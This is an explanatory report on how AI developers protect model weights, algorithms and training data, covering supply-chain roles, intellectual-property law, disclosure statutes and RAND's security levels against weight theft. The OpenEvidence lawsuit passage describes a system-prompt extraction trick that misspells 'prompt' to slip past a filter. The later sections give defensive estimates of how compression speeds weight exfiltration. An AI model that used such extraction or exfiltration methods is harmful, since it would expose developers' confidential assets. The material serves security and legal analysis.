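# How AI developers protect model weights, algorithms and training data, and how the supply chain shapes that protection

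## What do AI developers protect, and who handles it along the way?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models. Well-known developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Building a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and years of research. Copying one takes much less, because almost everything the work produces is information, whether a file, a dataset, a program or something an engineer has learned. Developers therefore keep much of it secret, using trade-secret law, contracts, computer security and rules about which employees may see what.

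AI developers also depend on other companies. Hardly any developer makes its own chips from start to finish, many rent the machines their models run on, and most buy at least some data. Some of these suppliers hold part of what the developer wants to protect, and others can observe it in use. Some of this information also gets out without wrongdoing, for instance when researchers change jobs or publish their results.

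### Weights, insights, data and code

A language model turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and turns the result back into words. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights (also called parameters), and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A program sets the weights during training by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the output it should have produced and adjusting the weights slightly, until the results are good.

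Anyone with the finished weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or help from its staff. They can also train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. A file of one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes, and either size fits on a single home computer drive.

Developers also guard what they know about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calls this algorithmic insight, which it defines as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some insights apply before or during training, such as a new model architecture or a rule for how much data a model of a given size needs. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning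 from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision. The definition excludes common knowledge in the field unless a developer has built it into a proprietary implementation.

Insights are valuable because they substitute for hardware. RAND reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This had the same effect as almost tripling the number of chips each year.

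Training data is the material a model learns from. Much of it is text from the web, books and public code. People produce a smaller part on request, such as worked solutions, sample conversations and ratings of answers. A dataset is separate from the method for assembling it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a new way of cleaning data at scale as an insight, but not the raw dataset.

Code here means the programs that prepare the data, spread training over thousands of chips and serve the finished model to users. Much of it is ordinary engineering, but some of it records insights, so the categories overlap. The RAND report gives the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documentation and in the memories of the people who developed it. A thief could get it from any of those places. Weights also overlap with insights, since someone who has the weights can work out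 some of the techniques used to produce them.

What someone gains by taking an asset also depends on the asset. Weights give them a model they can use immediately, but only that model. An algorithmic insight doesn't come with a model, but someone with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Someone without those resources may only be able to sell it. For example, a rival that obtained RLHF before its inventors described it publicly would have gained no new model, but could have used the method to make all its later models more useful.

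### Size, access, location and visibility

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how hard an insight is to protect depends on four properties: how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where and in what medium it exists, and whether outsiders can detect it from the system's behaviour. They made this list for insights, but it also applies reasonably well to the other assets.

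| Asset | Size | Who needs access | Where it is | What outsiders can infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | About a terabyte for a trillion parameters at one byte each | Many systems need to run the model; few people need the file | Servers for training, research and serving | They see answers and response times, not the numbers |
| Algorithmic insights | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Often whole research and engineering teams | Code, documents, messages, slides, memory | Anything from nothing to the whole idea |
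| Training data | Hundreds of gigabytes and up for a large text collection | Data teams, and often outside suppliers | Often one central store, plus any copies suppliers keep | Fragments, by probing the trained model |
| Code | Megabytes | Most engineers who work on the model | Shared repositories and laptops | Hints, from the speed and behaviour of the product |

The large size of model weights makes them easier to defend. In an extreme case, a spy might pick up stray electromagnetic or acoustic signals from a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it impractical to collect a full set of weights that way, but more feasible to collect an algorithmic insight or a password that protects one. The transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models, is so compact that experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a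 chat at a party. The report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so guarding just a few big files could leave valuable insights exposed.

A developer can keep weights on servers and off laptops, as RAND's earlier five-level scale for weight security requires at its second level. Developers can't confine ideas this way, because researchers have to know a technique to use or improve it. Techniques therefore end up in chat channels, on home computers and in slides for management.

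Visibility is the least predictable of the four. Outsiders can sometimes guess part of a model's architecture from published test results, or from the content and speed of its answers. The idea of a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, was easy to notice once such models were on sale, but a subtle training trick may leave no sign. Models also retain traces of their training data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released jointly with agencies in the US, the UK, Japan and elsewhere, describes attacks that exploit these traces. An attacker can test whether a particular item was in the data, extract items, or draw broader conclusions about the dataset.

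According to the RAND report, an insight's value also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and hardware, and on how long it takes before something better replaces it or another team finds it independently.

### Who holds what, and who can see it

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as a network of organisations whose relationships matter for developing or deploying AI. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides something the other's AI work depends on. The paper uses over 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. These documents omit private deals, so the real network must be denser. The supply chain is not linear, because organisations can fill several roles and data from users flows back to improve the models upstream. A cloud company, for example, may also train models and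 sell applications, while OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator.

It helps to ask about roles as well as firms. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes between the creators, hosts and users of data, models, programs and infrastructure. Hosts matter most for secrecy because they can hold something they didn't make and have no right to use.

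Data suppliers, which come near the start of the supply chain, provide the raw or processed data that developers use to train and test models. Cen and colleagues mention Scale AI and Mercor as examples. A supplier has copies of the data it delivers, at least until it deletes them. It also learns what a developer is trying to improve, because the developer has to describe the data it wants. For example, a developer that orders ten thousand worked problems in organic chemistry has to explain what counts as a good answer.

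Chip companies see much less. They know chip designs and order volumes, but they don't need weights or training data to make a standard chip. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* divides the production of an accelerator (a chip built for AI computation) into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia, with an estimated share of over 80% in graphics processors for AI, designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stated in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technologies. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the makers of these chips with the machines that print the circuits. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design some of their own chips. These custom chips are a partial exception, because a manufacturer may learn something about an algorithm from a chip that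 closely fits that kind of algorithm.

Server makers combine accelerators with memory, processors and network equipment and ship the finished machines. The machines contain nothing of the developer's at that point, but the makers have physical possession of them before the developer does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with components during final assembly or in transit, and the manufacturer might never know.

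The data centre's operator, which may be the developer itself or a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, holds the drives and memory that store the weights, data and code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could assist regulators, reports that these companies typically can't, by design, inspect or retain a customer's code, data or training settings. They do know who the customer is, what hardware it requested and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis. They also measure power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running properly, and some track how busy each chip is.

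Power readings alone can still reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 accelerator, using 930 five-second traces from seventeen open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) and twenty-five programs unrelated to AI. A classifier told training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a hardened detector still caught training at least 99% of the time, despite having no examples of the disguise being tested. A large training run uses many thousands of chips, so these figures may not hold for a full data centre. An operator could plausibly use the method to learn what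 kind of work a tenant is doing, but it does not recover the weights or the data.

An AI developer holds all of its model weights, algorithms and training data, and the companies whose tools it uses every day hold some of this material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of outside parties includes makers of collaboration software such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, makers of security products that can read the codebase, and contractors with access to technical systems. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to confirm which AI vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it.

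Many users reach a developer's model through a reseller. Some resellers are cloud marketplaces. Others are software companies that build a model into their own product, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls these companies user-facing providers. A reseller usually holds only an access key to the developer's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model, and can log the questions and answers that pass through its systems. Some hosts run the model themselves under licence, so they have the weights on their own machines.

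Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They can ask it as many questions as they are willing to pay for, within the developer's limits, and keep the answers.

Developers have some control over who holds each part of an AI system. They can build data centres or rent them, employ annotators or use a supplier, and sell only through their own interface or let a cloud company run the model. Supply-chain design means choosing who owns, makes, hosts, supplies and may inspect each part.

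### Six routes by which capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to others, whatever the route. It can happen in six ways:

- Theft, where an outsider or an employee takes weights, code, data or documents without permission.
- Copying of outputs, where someone puts many questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The technical term is distillation.
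- Staff moves. People change employers and bring what they know with them.
- Licensing, where the developer lets another company hold or use an asset under contract.
- Publication or open release. The developer describes a technique in a paper, or puts a model's weights online for anyone to download.
- Independent discovery, where another team arrives at the same technique without access to the first team's work.

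Different assets can spread in different ways. Model weights spread by theft, licence or open release, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers and no other team will arrive at the same ones independently. A departing researcher can take along an insight that fits in a sentence, and a rival can also discover it independently.

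## Which legal rights cover weights, algorithms and data?

In almost every country, it is illegal to steal weights or code but legal to discover a technique independently. Harder cases include a customer who coaxes a model into revealing its instructions, or a supplier who never signed a confidentiality agreement. No large jurisdiction has created an intellectual-property right specifically for AI models, so developers rely on rights designed for recipes, novels, machines and telephone directories. Trade-secret law fits best, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other kinds of intellectual property offer them so little protection.

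### The US test for a trade secret

The main US definition is in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the federal code. Congress let owners bring civil suits under it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, including formulas, methods, programs, codes and compilations. It then sets conditions, which a model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, separates into elements:

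1. The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value because it is secret.

The weights of a closed model qualify as a trade secret fairly easily. Outsiders don't know the numbers, and customers pay for access because they can't run the model themselves. A court would probably spend most of its time on whether the owner took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, including who had passwords, who could copy the file, and whether anyone checked. These measures don't have to be unbreakable, so a successful theft doesn't prove that the owner was careless.

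Putting weights online for anyone to download ends their trade-secret protection, whatever licence comes with them. A leak can end it too. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop a man from republishing code that unlocked DVDs, because the code had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. By the same logic, a developer whose weights leaked could still sue the thief, but might have no trade-secret claim against people who downloaded the weights after they had spread widely.

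A training method is harder to fit into the test. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model learns faster when trained on easy problems before hard ones. Researchers have published on that general idea since at least 2009, so the laboratory could claim only its particular schedule, meaning which problems come when and how it measures difficulty. It would have to describe the schedule precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from common knowledge and the ordinary skill of its engineers. The claim would also fail if competitors could easily infer the schedule from the finished model, or if another team had already published it.

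Datasets are difficult to protect because much of their content is often public. The statute lists compilations, so a selection of public web pages can be secret even though each page is not. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals ruling on insurance quotes, supports a similar conclusion about copying through a public website. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's analysis, recounts that the defendants' bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. The court held that any visitor's ability to obtain a single quote didn't settle whether taking so many was misappropriation. For a training set, the secret would be the choice of pages, the filtering and the proportions of the mixture, and the developer would have no claim over the pages themselves.

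### Reverse engineering and independent discovery

A developer that owns a trade secret can sue people who acquire, use or disclose the information wrongfully, but it has no exclusive right to use that information. Section 1839 lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper means of getting it, and excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The plaintiff has to show the wrongful act. In June 2026, for example, a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over former staff for the second time, because asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

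Independent discovery is a complete defence to a trade secret claim. If two laboratories independently develop the same method for training a reasoning model, both can use it and keep it as a trade secret. Either can also publish the method, which ends the other's trade secret protection.

Reverse engineering means working out how something functions by examining it. ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, describes the practice as "uniformly accepted", even for products that contain trade secrets. A researcher may therefore time a model's answers to guess at its architecture. The defence may also let someone who lawfully buys a phone examine the model weights stored on it, unless a contract forbids this. Whether breaking such a contractual ban makes reverse engineering an improper means also matters for distillation, but Beck Reed Riden describes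 this as an open question in the US.

The EU and China use similar tests, since all three follow the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It allows independent discovery and lets people study or take apart a publicly available product. A valid contract can remove that freedom for someone who lawfully possesses a product that isn't publicly available.

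China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has comparable conditions, and its Supreme People's Court recognises both defences. But proof is easier for plaintiffs in China. An owner who offers preliminary evidence of its secrecy measures and of infringement can shift the burden to the accused company, which must then show that the information was not a trade secret. This could help a developer a great deal, because the evidence of what a rival did with a stolen method is usually on the rival's servers.

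### How contracts with suppliers keep the secret alive

A developer can also lose a trade secret without publishing it, by sharing it under the wrong terms or none. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that if an owner discloses a secret to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential, "his property right is extinguished".

Developers routinely give cloud hosts their weights, annotators their marking guidelines, outside testers early models, and chip designers details of the calculations they want to speed up. This information can remain secret as long as each recipient has a duty of confidence. Courts sometimes infer such a duty from the circumstances, but a written agreement is much easier to prove. The recipient's subcontractors must have the duty too. If a data supplier signs a confidentiality agreement and then gives the developer's secret marking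 guidelines to five hundred freelancers who sign nothing, those freelancers may have no duty to keep them confidential.

Information can also lose its trade-secret status when the confidentiality agreement covering it expires, as a federal court in New York held in *Structured Capital Solutions v. Commerzbank* (2016). A three-year limit may suit a marketing plan, but it is a poor choice for model weights that a licensee will still have after the agreement ends.

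A contract also gives a developer separate rights, which can cover information that fails the trade-secret test. A developer can forbid customers from probing its model even if what they would find isn't secret. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who receives leaked weights from a dishonest licensee has made no promise to the developer, though they can be liable under trade-secret law if they knew or should have known where the file came from. US copyright law also limits contracts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected X's contract claims over the scraping of public posts, partly because they would have given X a private version of copyright over material its users had written.

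### Does a weights file have an author?

Copyright would be useful for protecting weights because it continues after publication. A developer whose weights leaked could demand that websites take them down, including sites that had nothing to do with the leak. But copyright requires an author, and in the US the author must be human. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where a computer scientist had named a machine as the sole author of a picture.

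The case for copyright in weights starts from the human choices behind them. Engineers choose the architecture, data and training settings, and they often discard several attempts before keeping one. Compiled software is a precedent of sorts, because copyright covers the numbers a compiler produces from a programmer's source code, even though no human wrote them.

The analogy between training and compiling is weak, though. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the result. Training searches for numbers that reduce the error, and no engineer could explain why a particular weight is 0.013 instead of 0.012. US law also denies copyright to processes, systems and methods of operation, and weights look more like a working part than a piece of writing. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't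 give users enough control over an AI system's output to be its authors. An engineer who picks a learning rate seems to have even less control over each weight. There is little case law on weights, but a developer would be unwise to count on copyright in the US.

EU law raises similar doubts because it requires the author's own intellectual creation. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise rights. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had shaped it through prompts and settings. In a case about weights themselves at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, however, the successful argument was unfair competition. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a model that turned video of users into comic-style images, and a competing app used one with matching structure and parameters. In 2025 the court treated the structure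 and parameters as a legally protected competitive interest because Douyin had invested in developing them. Developers in China may therefore have a claim that doesn't depend on authorship or secrecy.

Copyright applies more clearly to code. All three jurisdictions treat computer programs as literary works, so copying a training program line by line infringes copyright even if the program has leaked. But copyright protects only the program's text. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that it doesn't cover a program's functionality, so a rival may write new code that does the same job. Under the US rule on human authorship, copyright is also doubtful for code that an AI system writes with little human input.

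### Patents on training methods

A patent is the only available right that stops people from using an invention they developed independently. If a laboratory patents a training method, a competitor who discovers it independently still can't use it without permission in the country that granted the patent. The patent lasts twenty years from filing, which is a long time in AI.

To get a patent, a developer must disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish applications after eighteen months. Publication reveals the method to everyone, including people in countries where the developer has no patent. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because training happens inside a competitor's data centre and may leave no trace in the product.

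US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas. Under *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it eligible for a patent, and mathematics counts as abstract. The appeals court for patent cases applied this to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a case about scheduling television broadcasts and live events. It held that using established machine-learning methods on a new kind of data is not eligible. An improvement to machine learning itself is more likely to be eligible. Later in 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a review panel at the US patent office accepted that a Google DeepMind application claimed more than an abstract idea. The application described a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability at earlier ones.

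The European Patent Office excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, and its examiners look for a technical purpose or effect. China excludes rules and methods for mental activities but accepts algorithm claims that solve a technical problem. These systems offer little protection for the weights, which are the result of a method and change with every training run.

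Patents matter even to developers who prefer secrecy, because someone else may patent the method they are keeping secret. US law gives a company a defence if it can prove that it used the method commercially in the US at least a year before the patent's filing date. A laboratory with a secret method therefore has a reason to keep dated records of its use. Patents have not kept the field's central design, the transformer, exclusive. Google holds a US patent on a form of it, but practically every rival builds on transformers.

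### Collections of data

Copyright in a compilation covers the selection and arrangement, if they are original, but not the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court set this rule in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, and rejected the argument that hard work alone is enough for copyright. A corpus of every web page a crawler could reach shows little creative selection. A small, carefully chosen set of examples has a better claim to copyright, but a rival can still copy the individual facts in it.

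Commissioned material is different because people wrote it, so copyright may protect it. Each of ten thousand worked problems in organic chemistry, for example, may be a separate copyright work. Its first owner may be the chemist, if freelance, or the supplier, if the chemist is its employee. The developer owns the copyright only if the contracts transfer it at each step from the first owner to the developer.

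The EU has an additional right for databases, under a 1996 directive. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can, for fifteen years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of them, even if the contents aren't original. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts towards this investment, but money spent on creating data doesn't. The right may therefore suit a cleaned-up web corpus better than a set of synthetic examples, even if the synthetic set cost more. It also belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU, so a US laboratory may not qualify for a dataset it assembled in California.

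Weights probably aren't a database under the directive, which requires independent items that a user can access individually. A single weight means nothing without the others.

China has no equivalent right, and its courts have again used unfair-competition law. In a 2024 dispute over a Mandarin speech dataset for training AI, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the data was no longer a trade secret because the plaintiff had released it publicly. The plaintiff still won because its rival had used the dataset without complying with its open licence. A US plaintiff in that position would have had to rely mainly on the licence.

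### The lawsuits over extracted system prompts

A Massachusetts lawsuit between two medical AI companies gave a US court its clearest chance so far to rule on how secrecy applies to a model that answers questions from strangers. OpenEvidence, which runs a question-answering system for doctors, sued Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie in February 2025. The dispute was about OpenEvidence's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a user's question to control how the model responds. The complaint alleged that Mullie wanted, in his own words, the "full prompt with exemplars". In one input, he asked whether bacitracin belongs to a certain class of antibiotics and then asked for the "pr0mpt", spelled with a zero, presumably to get past a filter. This technique, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores the developer's restrictions, is called prompt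 injection.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had identified no trade secret and no misappropriation. It also argued that the federal computer-fraud statute doesn't apply to public websites. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway described its questions as lawful reverse engineering through a public interface.

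If a user can get a prompt by asking for it, a court might well call it readily ascertainable. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, compares the prompt with the source code of commercial software. Companies can sell a compiled program and still keep its source code secret because the code is difficult to recover from the program. OpenEvidence could argue that its prompt was similarly hard to obtain, since users had to trick the model to see it. But tricking a model with one cleverly worded sentence is much easier than recovering source code from a compiled program.

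The prompt also raises the question of whether the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Chambers reports that appeals courts applying Massachusetts law have recently looked for concrete contractual and technical limits. A company can't lock a system prompt away, because the model has to process it to answer customers. Its safeguards are login checks, terms of use, filters and instructions for the model not to reveal the prompt. Nobody knows yet whether a judge would treat an instruction that the model sometimes fails to follow as a reasonable measure.

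OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, before any ruling on these points. By then Pathway had been bought by Doximity, a network for medical professionals that OpenEvidence had sued separately in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to continue its allegations in the Doximity case. Its amended complaint there left out the trade-secret claim and alleged computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property), according to Doximity's quarterly report (2026). On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed.

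That was the last substantive ruling on OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported a settlement in October 2026. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the companies settled while they were still exchanging evidence and asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently. The court did not decide whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. For developers, the practical lesson is to have users accept clear terms and to control who can log in, because the contract and computer-fraud claims survived the court's scrutiny, while OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim.

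### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws require developers to disclose some of what they would rather keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires this for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its requirements took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems available to Californians.

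| Duty | Who receives the information | Main content | Treatment of trade secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, parameter count, training method, design choices, data, computing power | Officials must keep it confidential |
| EU information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Capabilities, limits and what they need for their own compliance | The duty leaves trade-secret protection intact |
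| EU training-content summary | The public | Main data collections and most-used web domains | A standard template limits the detail |
| California training-data summary | The public | Twelve items, including dataset sources or owners, size ranges, licensing and cleaning | No express exemption |

The technical documentation the EU requires reveals the most, but only officials see it. Filing information confidentially with a regulator doesn't end its trade secret protection, although it adds another place the information could leak from. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two EU duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still publish the training-content summary.

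Under the Act's recitals, that summary should be broad in scope "instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's July 2025 template has large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They don't have to disclose their filtering recipe or the exact data mixture, which are probably worth more to a rival than knowing that a model was trained on a well-known website. Developers can also describe licensed datasets in general terms, so they can often keep a supplier's identity confidential.

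California's AB 2013 goes further on its face, because it requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the datasets. However, it requires only a high-level summary and leaves developers to judge how much detail is enough. Senate Bill 53, a separate California law on safety disclosures by the largest developers, expressly lets them redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such clause.

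xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged AB 2013 in federal court in December 2025. Its complaint described the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and claimed both the datasets and the ways xAI used them as trade secrets. Part of its argument was that the state was taking property without compensation. This theory has a respectable origin in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause. xAI also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech.

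Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had standing to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to win its takings claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and its description was too abstract. A developer must be just as specific when it sues someone for stealing a trade secret. It can give the details without losing the secret, because courts can accept them under seal.

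Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stressed that the ruling left the law's constitutionality open. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction normally requires a likelihood of success. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), and a more detailed description of its datasets could still change the result.

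## How do developers stop model weights from being stolen?

A developer can sue only after a theft, and a lawsuit is unlikely to bring a foreign intelligence service to court, so developers also try to make the weights physically hard to take. Most public discussion of the problem uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

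### Five kinds of attacker

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or guessing a password. Others involve people or physical access. A spy can bribe an engineer, apply for a job at the company, tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre, or take part in an armed break-in. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods against real targets somewhere. Protection against one method does little against the others, since keeping software updated won't stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

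RAND divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each class. Each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
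| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Few copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a waiting period for changes to the code that controls access |
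| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, armed guards, eight independent layers of defence |

To work out which defences belong at which level, RAND asked the experts how likely each attack method was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. They put the chance of bribing a useful insider at 60–80% for a crime syndicate and over 80% for a top-priority state operation. They put the chance of getting a spy hired at no more than 20% for the syndicate and over 80% for the state. An attempt counted as a success if it helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it didn't obtain the whole file. The figures are rounded and based on opinion, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states.

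### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists, has drafted a more detailed design for the top level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, released in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but this doesn't mean that either company endorses it.

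Thiergart and colleagues envision the main user as a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could forgo those sales and cut the model off from the internet.

The outer part of the design is a network with no connection to any outside system. Staff use it from rooms that follow US government rules for handling highly classified intelligence. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices and are shielded against stray signals. The network can cover several sites, and traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. New training data first goes to a separate staging area, where software and sometimes people check it for hidden attacks.

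The weight enclaves are isolated parts of a data centre inside this network that hold the weights and limit how much data can leave. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and enclaves at different facilities can't have a direct network link. Any work that needs the weights happens inside an enclave, including training, running the model, and research into how the model works internally. If the model proposes an experiment and writes code for it, that code runs outside the enclave, in the wider network.

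An enclave runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, and engineers can't type commands into a live session, as they normally would when debugging. These rules are strict because harmless-looking code can leak a model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position in the file, which someone could call repeatedly until they had every weight. Thiergart and colleagues extend the signing rule to the accelerators, along with other chip features that the next section covers.

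Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights or on the keys that encrypt them, and at least one of the two must hold the highest of five internal clearances. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms. An attacker who has bribed one engineer would still have to bribe or deceive another.

The last measure is a physical cap on outgoing data. Hardware at the enclave's boundary can't send more than a fixed amount per second, whatever software an attacker controls. If staff need to move more than that, they carry it out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. The cap relies on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave.

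### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

Transferring one terabyte out over a 10 Gbit/s connection, which is modest for a data centre, takes about 13 minutes. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 93 days.

Delaying a thief is useful mainly because it gives the defender time to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief who needs three days succeeds 97% of the time, and one who needs 93 days 39% of the time.

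Thieves can also compress the weights before moving them. A company that compresses a model for everyday use needs it to keep running fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from two bytes per parameter to a sixteenth of that size, and after further training it scored only 1.6% lower on a standard knowledge test. They project ratios of 100 or more for larger models but did not show that a model compressed that much still works. If the sixteenfold result holds for a trillion-parameter model, a thief would have to move 125 gigabytes instead of the terabyte the model takes up at one byte per parameter.

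| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | 125 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days | 9 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2.5 years |

The last row uses the limit RAND suggests for SL4, about 5% of the size of the weights per year. That averages 13 kbit/s, slower than a dial-up modem. For SL5, RAND would let more data leave the isolated network, up to 50 gigabytes a month, but several people would have to review and approve it. At that rate, transferring the compressed file would take only two and a half months, so for a model of this size the review matters more than the limit. RAND anticipated compression and advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

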